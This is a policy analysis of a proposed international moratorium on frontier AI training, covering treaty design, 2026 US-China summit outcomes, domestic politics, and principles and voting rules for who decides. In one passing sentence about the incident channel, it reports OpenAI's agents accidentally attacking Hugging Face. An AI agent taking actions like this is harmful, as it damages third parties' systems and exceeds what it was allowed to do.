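Finke assumes that NATO countries and China sign, that some less capable countries stay out, and that members can't switch off one another's chips. He recommends a five-year agreement in that case. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the training limit, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if it cited extraordinary events.

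The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider began building one, a member could give notice and train again by the time it opened. The twelve-month period in the 2025 draft would be safer for the remaining members, but a government that feared an outsider would find it harder to accept. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed.

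An end date makes joining easier, because a government knows how much it is giving up and for how long. But companies would prepare to restart as the date approached, and Finke notes that members might need further restrictions to stop them. Ending the agreement when experts judge AI safe enough would fit its purpose better, but members might disagree with the experts or suspect them of changing the standard.

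Gan's model suggests that short terms also protect against undetected cheating. If a pause lasts less than 12 months, the follower can't overtake the leader before the leader restarts on schedule. After a year of compliance, however, the safe length of a further term would be only 8.6 months, because both countries would have more chips. Five years is far too long for this protection to work, so Finke's plan would depend much more on inspections than a series of short pauses would. But short pauses would give safety researchers less certainty and require new negotiations every few months.

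### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors seven years later. Within months, their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit two more sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

North Korea reversed its 1993 decision to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the notice period ended. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal again, claiming that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993.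 It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members leave over extraordinary events that threaten their supreme interests. Finke notes that North Korea cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that many members, including the United States, still don't recognise the withdrawal. Their objection did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. The UN imposed sanctions more than three years after North Korea announced it was leaving.

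Inspectors had found the problem early. The main failure was that governments couldn't agree on a response that was both strong enough and safe enough, partly because North Korea could have shelled Seoul. Gan's model leaves out this difficulty by assuming that every finding is true and public, and that the other side restarts as soon as it would benefit from doing so.

The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also supports including an exit clause. About 190 countries have joined the treaty, many of them able to build a bomb, and only North Korea has used the clause. The right to leave probably helped persuade governments to join. Countries would have more reason to leave a training moratorium, because frontier AI offers large commercial gains as well as military ones.

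Members of a moratorium would also have much less time to respond. North Korea took nearly four years to go from its second withdrawal to its first nuclear test, whereas a country that left with 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The draft would require a departing member to give up its clusters first, but a government willing to expel inspectors could also keep its chips. If the United States or China did this, the other's quickest peaceful response would be to resume frontier training.

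## What the United States and China have been willing to accept

A moratorium could not work without both the United States and China. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings, where they agreed to hold talks on its risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has offered to stop or limit training.

American announcements can make these results sound larger than they are. The Trump administration calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump dislikes the term AI. Its statements about SI therefore refer to AI in general, not only to the superhuman systems that campaigners want to ban.

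### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to open a direct dialogue on AI safety, but *For Trump in China, a tonal shift yields few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain how it would work. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists AI among the technology issues that the leaders "lightly" discussed. Neither government's account of the meeting mentioned the wider competition over technology.

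The main political result in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) is an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments have used the phrase since, and China now presents AI safety as part of that relationship.

The May summit revived talks that had lapsed when the American administration changed. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment.

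### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the only AI outcomes that appear in both governments' texts. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

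The American and Chinese texts differ on the timing of the next exchange and the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as expecting the exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as expecting it "in November 2026". The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The name itself is unimportant, but the discrepancy shows that one government can announce an agreement that the other's text does not reflect.

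Neither text explains when a government should use the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November, two days before the next summit, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

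The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating it as an American operation. Officials enforcing a moratorium could use the same line to ask about a suspicious data centre. But the September texts do not require either government to answer such a question or let anyone inspect the site.

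The leaders' own statements differed more than the texts did. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", a sign, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), that he still opposed new guardrails. According to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026), Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reported "no specific new AI developments" from the summit, and Trump named the Justice Department as the main safeguard.

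China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, put more emphasis on cooperation. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang says the leaders agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. He also says fairness between the two countries includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". China could use this principle to object to a moratorium that froze the American lead, and to the chip controls that help maintain it.

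Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and said one purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The plan contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

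### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. This seems to be the furthest the two governments have gone, but there is no published definition of what the guardrails would require.

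The phrase does not appear in the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, but it presents a plan to develop the wider relationship as agreed by both sides.

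On the same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry reported that he called for cooperation on superintelligence, but it described no mechanism. Trump may see a bilateral understanding with Xi as different from global rules. A moratorium would need both, since other countries also have enough chips for large training runs.

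Bessent described a further understanding on 20 November, after returning from China. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he gives two versions. In the first, people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no major military operation should begin without human involvement. If an officer ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, that would break the first version but probably not the second.

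The official Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI, whereas both governments published the narrower commitment on nuclear weapons in 2024. Until China confirms the new understanding, it is best treated as Bessent's description of a conversation. The understanding would also be difficult to verify, because an inspector cannot easily tell afterwards whether a person or a program made a military decision. It would not restrict training, because it concerns how armed forces use AI.

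Trump, Xi and Russia's president Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

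| Meeting | Result on AI | Who reported it | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Direct dialogue on AI safety | Bessent | Format and dates |
| Washington, September | AI dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | Whether it can decide anything |
| Washington, September | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Which incidents count and who responds |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" | BigGo Finance | What they require |
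| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military action | Bessent | What counts as major, and how to check |

By early December, neither government appeared to have announced the dialogue session due in November. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI before the September summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so they may still be in contact without publicizing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

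### Pressures in the United States

Trump has the most influence over whether the United States would join a moratorium. Berkowitz notes that Trump has said beating China is mainly what matters in the AI race, and his administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. The administration has restricted AI when it saw a particular security threat, as with Anthropic's models in June. A moratorium would be a bigger step for Trump, because he would have to limit American companies in return for limits on Chinese ones. But no statute commits the country to his position, so he or a successor could reverse it quickly.

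The Treasury's position differs only slightly. Bessent led the work on the incident channel, but he also calls America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, talks with China are worth having as long as they don't slow American developers. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips in data centres abroad.

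Congress could block a moratorium even if a president wanted one. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but would still need a law to impose a lasting ban on domestic training. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators of both parties wanted to keep some regulation possible, but few have backed anything like the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill.

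Democrats won the November midterm elections and will control Congress from January. Speaker Mike Johnson, who rejects a moratorium, will then lose control of the House agenda, which could help bills on testing or emergency shutdowns. But Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him.

The companies disagree about regulation, but most oppose a halt. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, among others, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Even if Anthropic's side won completely, the result might be compulsory tests and slower releases rather than a training ban. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*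 want to make a slowdown possible, but they have much less money to spend on elections.

Investors have more to lose than the companies' founders. In 2025 seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, so a fall in their share prices would reduce the value of pension funds and retirement accounts. Companies could still sell access to existing models during a moratorium, but their share prices depend on expectations of much better models and much higher sales. Trump often cites the stock market as a measure of his success.

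Polls have found more Americans worried about AI than excited by it, but voters most often confront the industry over data centres near their homes. Local opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of projects in about three months of 2025, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Many of them object to higher electricity bills, noise or water use. They could slow the growth of computing capacity, but they may not want a treaty, and a company could satisfy many of them by building elsewhere.

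Suspicion of China makes it harder to persuade any of these groups to support a joint halt. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned shortly before the Shenzhen meeting over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. A president who proposed letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres would face the same suspicion.

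### Pressures in China

Chinese leaders talk about AI's dangers more readily than Trump does. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. Some prominent scientists have gone further, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, who has joined Western researchers in calling for red lines on dangerous AI.

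But Xi used the same Politburo session to demand self-reliance in chips and software, and the party sees no need to choose between safety and rapid development. The party's idea of keeping AI under control also includes controlling the content models produce for the public. Xi can therefore repeat that AI must stay under human control without implying that anyone should stop building it.

China's industrial policy depends heavily on putting AI to use. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Factories and hospitals could do much of this with existing models. China might therefore lose less from a ban on training than from restrictions on use, which gives its leaders one practical reason to consider a moratorium.

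Local governments have more to lose. Many provinces have included AI and data centres in their growth plans, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that some had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. In July 2025, Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was worried about waste, but his question suggests that Beijing already has trouble restraining local officials.

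China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining shows how this could affect enforcement. Bitcoin mining, like AI training, uses large numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Much of the industry left within months, but researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China still had about a fifth of the world's mining capacity in January 2022, because some miners carried on in secret. A frontier data centre would be much harder to hide than a bitcoin mine, but smaller clusters might survive for longer, particularly if a local government wanted the tax revenue.

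The chip shortage gives Beijing reasons both to accept a moratorium and to refuse one. A moratorium would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up while American developers paused, but it could also keep China behind the United States. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy from Nvidia because it wants to build its own supply. If he is right, Beijing is already accepting slower training in return for independence from foreign chips. It would then probably find a limit on training easier to accept than the cap on chip production in Scher and colleagues' draft, because the cap would prevent that independence.

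Taiwan would complicate any agreement on chip factories. Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that he did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua. A limit on training inside the United States and China would avoid that dispute, at least at first.

### China's proposals for global rules

China has put forward more plans for international institutions than the United States has. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports a role for the UN and stresses that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. Xi again called for shared rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

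These proposals appeal to countries with few chips and little influence in Washington. The cooperation organisation would help developing countries acquire AI and coordinate standards, and it would give China a leading place among them. None of the plans limits training. An organisation whose members joined to get more AI would be poorly suited to enforcing a moratorium, although it could help persuade them that a ban was not just a way to keep them behind.

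China's support for UN governance also has limits. China was not among the first signatories of the Call for Control or the Paris Call. It may have stayed out for reasons of diplomacy or timing, but its own proposals leave it much freer to decide who examines Chinese models.

### Hopeful and sceptical readings

On a hopeful reading, the two governments are building habits and contacts they could later use for something stronger. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and credits the May summit with making dialogue on AI more practical. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that concern about AI safety was rising quickly among Chinese elites, though it was still linked to competition. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who valued the September summit, though it produced no major breakthroughs,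 because working groups can keep disputes from escalating.

George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expects the two governments to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. That is a reasonable way to repair a relationship, but it may be too slow for AI. Trust gained from farm trade would also do little to answer the questions about hidden data centres.

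The nuclear hotline is the optimists' best precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963 and signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than seven weeks later, but they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. The hotline itself did not limit either country's weapons. It was still in place in 1986, when the Soviet Union had almost ten times as many warheads as in 1963.

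*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, finds that the May summit produced few major new deals and predicts that future meetings will manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. After Shenzhen, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could strain even the present détente. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two sides maintain it, as they intend to. If it collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily end too.

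For a moratorium, the sceptical reading fits the record better, because nothing agreed in 2026 has required either country to give up a training run. The dialogue and the incident channel let both countries keep training at full speed, as would human control over military decisions. A government that expected the race to continue would have good reason to accept all three. They are still evidence of shared concern, since neither government would need an incident channel if it thought AI incidents were trivial.

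### What a change of position would look like

Nuclear testing is again a useful comparison, because the Soviet Union and the United States both publicly offered to limit their own tests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. The three countries suspended tests that November. The suspension lasted almost three years, without a treaty or inspectors, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

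Neither Trump nor Xi has made an offer of this kind about AI. A serious offer would specify a training limit, a starting date and what the other country had to do in return. It could start with a limit just above the largest training run so far. That would not stop any training on the first day, but the two governments would have to agree on how to count FLOP and who could check. The first pause could also be short, because in Gan's model the follower needs at least about a year to overtake a leader that has stopped.

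Smaller steps would also be more informative than another statement about human control:

- The two governments could put limits on training on the agenda of their AI dialogue and send officials with the authority to negotiate them.
- They could let each other's inspectors test verification equipment at one data centre in each country, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did at their nuclear test sites in 1988.
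- The United States could pass a law that lets its government stop a training run under an international agreement.
- China could publish a training limit that applies to its own developers, including those working for the armed forces.

Each of these would require the government to give up some secrecy, bargaining power or freedom to train before it knew whether its rival would follow. The inspection trial is probably the easiest of the four, since it requires no halt in training and could take place at a civilian site that neither country considers sensitive. It would also show whether Washington and Beijing are willing to let a rival see inside their data centres, which the 2026 agreements do not require.

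## Who speaks for the people affected

The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. Other governments are not part of the two countries' AI dialogue, and most of them also took no part in the earlier agreements on AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examines seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 summit. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none.

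| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The first figure depends on which initiatives the UN body chose. One was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it measures participation, not influence. Italy, for example, took part in all seven but could not stop a training run in Tennessee. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes over 100 countries as having "no meaningful voice" in AI governance.

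Participation has widened since 2024. In February 2026, India hosted the first global AI summit held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, which mostly concerns access to AI. The UN's 40-expert scientific panel on AI began a three-year term the same month, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). In July, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to Stokel-Walker. China's World AI Cooperation Organization also started that month, with 29 signatory countries.

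None of these bodies can limit training. The panel assesses evidence, and governments use the Dialogue to exchange views. Tony Oweke, who helped secure both for the UN, says the next chance to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028. He also complains that AI companies call for international cooperation but have not shown up "in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN, thinks only a few companies and their home governments can slow AI down.

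The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, made a similar complaint to the Human Rights Council in September, warning that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A week later he wrote to governments and AI developers, asking them to act urgently (*The New Indian Express*, 2026, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*).

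### Two principles for deciding who gets a say

Political philosophers have two main answers to who should take part in a decision. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines the first, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Its example comes from a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries benefit and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to object. A company whose next model might endanger people worldwide is in much the same position as the billionaire.

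Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, points out that organisers can't invite only the people a decision will actually affect, because who is affected depends on what the participants decide. He therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would affect. He accepts that this would mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Since that can't be done, he suggests international law could instead require compensation for people whose interests suffer.

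The rival all-subjected principle holds that only the people a rule binds should have a say in it. Andrić (2020) defines one version, under which a person should take part in a decision if and only if it legally binds them. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, also discusses a version based on coercion, meaning threats of sanctions. Goodin illustrates the difference between the two principles with a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same stock.

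The choice between them matters a great deal for a moratorium.

| Who should have a say | On a moratorium | On continuing to train |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone possibly affected | Everyone | Everyone |
| Everyone legally bound | People in member countries | Nobody abroad, since no rule binds them |
| Everyone coerced | People in member countries, and in holdouts that face sanctions or force | Nobody abroad |

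The all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by a rule, has an odd result here. A Kenyan who was never going to train a frontier model would get a say on a ban on training one, but not on an American training run that might kill her. Someone who relies on this principle can object that a two-country moratorium lacks the world's consent without noticing that the current AI race lacks it too.

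In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that the all-subjected principle also supports giving the vote to far more people than any country does, because governments increasingly write laws that apply to foreigners abroad. American law forbids a hacker in Nairobi from shutting down a data centre in Texas. If this counts as binding Kenyans, they have a claim to a say in the rules that protect training runs there. But that reading makes the all-subjected principle almost as broad as the all-affected principle.

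Valentini rejects both principles as general rules. A rejected suitor is deeply affected by someone else's choice of spouse but has no right to vote on it, and pupils don't vote on the exams their teacher sets. Valentini argues that who should decide depends on what the practice is for, which values are at stake and what is feasible, and finds it more plausible that whoever decides should take other people's interests into account. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, also finds neither principle satisfactory, and wants to settle together who decides, where the decision applies and which issues it covers. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* argues that none of the five reasons it considers explains why being affected by a decision should give anyone a right to take part in it.

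These are good objections to giving everyone a vote on everything, but they are weaker against giving people some say over frontier training, because a decision that might kill strangers is not a private matter like marriage. A person can reject the all-affected principle and still think nobody should impose such a risk on others without their agreement. Goodin's fallback of compensation could repay a country that lost income under a ban, but nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction.

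However, the all-affected principle doesn't favour a ban, because everyone affected has a claim to be heard, whether a moratorium or continued training affects them. That includes patients who might be cured by a better model as well as people who might die in an AI catastrophe.

The principle can be met without a worldwide referendum. Fung and Gray list weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak at the UN or a requirement that decision-makers review how their decisions affect outsiders. Governments could adopt these for frontier training without first agreeing on who should vote.

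### What people say in surveys

Surveys show widespread worry about AI but provide much less evidence of people's views on enforcement. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, reports that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans in a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

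Neither question mentions a ban. People who think AI is moving too fast might want slower releases, stricter tests or help for workers who lose their jobs. The Quinnipiac figure also combines people who are very worried with people who are somewhat worried.

Polls that do ask about stopping find lower or less certain support. In April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 Americans and estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose one. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults, and 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and requiring proof of safety first sounds like common sense, so the question attracts people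 who would not support a treaty.

Opinion on AI differs sharply between countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. But Ipsos surveys people online, and in several poorer countries its samples have been more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

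An older survey that also reached people offline found different results for Latin America. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) analyses 2019 interviews with more than 150,000 people in 142 countries. Interviewers asked them whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 49% expected mostly harm, slightly more than in North America. In China, 9% expected mostly harm and 59% expected mostly help. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is more useful for showing how samples affect results than for judging what people think now.

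People who are optimistic about AI may also want it regulated. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Trust in AI was higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%), but 70% of all respondents thought regulation was necessary.

There is little evidence on what people in China think of a pause. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing asked 566 people online about the open letter. Just over a quarter supported pausing models more powerful than GPT-4, but more than 90% wanted a framework for the ethics, safety and governance of large models. The sample was small and may not represent the country. Respondents in China may also be reluctant to criticise a policy that the government supports.

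None of these surveys asked whether people would accept foreign inspectors, pay more for cloud computing or support an attack on a data centre in a country that refused to stop. A useful poll would describe the training limit, who enforces it and what it might cost, and ask the same question in the United States, China and a range of poorer countries. Without such a poll, governments can say that many of their citizens want AI to slow down, but not that those citizens want this treaty.

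### The civil society call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026 a group of civil society organisations called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. The call had over 60 signatories, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. One of them, the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, published the text.

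According to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), the signatories define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the "potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans". They ask governments to ban the development, financing and sale of such models at once and start negotiating a binding international agreement. Companies should also stop deploying them, and investors should pause their funding. The moratorium would last until five conditions are met:

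1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, against international safety and human rights standards.
2. Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents, failed tests and what they did about them.
3. Companies must prevent human rights and environmental harm throughout their supply chains, and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
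5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors, such as health and finance.

This goes much further than a training ban, because it would also take existing models off the market. It has no FLOP limit, and an inspector would struggle to apply a definition based on potential harm. The first condition is also hard to combine with a halt in development, since assessors need finished models to certify. Governments could solve this by requiring the standards and assessors to be in place before development restarts, then certifying each new model as it appears.

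The signatories' reasons are broader than those of MIRI or the Future of Life Institute. They mention the threat to human existence but give more space to fraud, surveillance, weapons, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth. Many of these harms come from models that already exist, which is why the signatories want to stop deployment and sale. They also object to letting "a handful of private companies" decide how much danger the public should accept, but none of their five conditions gives the public a vote on when to restart.

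Other campaigners ask for less than a moratorium. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, describes an October letter from 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mostly from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of what he calls the global majority. They want inclusive oversight centred on human rights, and he mentions no demand for a halt. Pielemeier, whose organisation helped produce the letter, compares it with three others, including the AI employees' *Pacing the Frontier*, and finds that few people signed more than one. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published five days before the moratorium call.

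Civil society groups can raise harms that ministries miss, particularly in countries whose governments want investment from AI companies. They can't claim to represent a country's people, though, because nobody elected them. Their letters show that support for a moratorium extends beyond AI researchers and rich countries, but not how widespread it is.

### Four ways to decide

Governments that want to give the people affected more say have to choose a voting rule. The table compares four rules, including that of the American and Chinese council in Scher and colleagues' draft. The population shares are approximate.

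| Decision rule | Whose governments decide | Who could block a moratorium | Who could lift one by vote | Who could leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of the United States and China | 21% of the world's people | Either country | Both together | Any member, on twelve months' notice |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries; the five with vetoes have 25% of the world's people | Any permanent member, or any seven members | Nine members, with no veto | Nobody |
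| One vote per country | All countries | Half of those voting | A majority of those voting | Any country, since UN General Assembly votes bind nobody |
| Montreal Protocol's double majority | All members | More than a third of members voting, or half of either the developing or the developed group | The same double majority | Any member after four years, on one year's notice |

The two-country council is the easiest to set up and the least representative. It would let either leader keep the ban even if everyone else wanted it to end, because the draft has no end date and both leaders have to agree to lift it. In practice, the United States or China could end a moratorium under any of these rules by resuming training, so the rule matters most to countries that can't end it that way.

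Enforcing a moratorium through the Security Council would also give Russia, France and Britain a veto, but not India, the most populous country, or any country in Africa or Latin America. Who controls a ban depends partly on whether it has an end date. The sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had none, so the United States and Britain could keep them in place for years despite French and Russian pressure. If a resolution on training expired after two years, any permanent member could end the ban by vetoing its renewal.

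Giving each country one vote would remove the veto, but it would not represent people equally. India's 1.4 billion people would have the same single vote as Tuvalu's 10,000. The 97 least populous UN members could form a bare majority with less than 4% of the world's people.

Two recent votes show how the UN's version works. In October 2026 the General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States against (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026). In November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Russia had proposed the draft, which supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue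 (РАПСИ, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026). Russia's sponsorship may have reduced support for it. Still, if 57 countries will vote against a text that supports two existing bodies, a binding limit on training would face much stronger resistance.

The Montreal Protocol's rule is the most useful model because it protects two groups with different interests. Members try to reach consensus first. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can tighten or relax limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it.

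The Protocol's original 1987 rule required support from two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the chemicals. A version based on computing capacity would give the United States a veto by itself, because it has well over half of the world's AI chips. Members replaced the consumption test in 1990, at the same meeting where they set up a fund to help developing countries comply.

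For AI, one group could be the countries with large clusters of chips, and the other could be all remaining countries. If the first group had ten members, the United States and China would need three more countries to block a decision. Neither government is likely to accept this rule for limits on its own training. They might accept it for decisions that mainly affect others, such as when to punish a holdout or how to share access to models. Other countries could reasonably ask for the same rule on lifting the ban, since restarting training could endanger them too.

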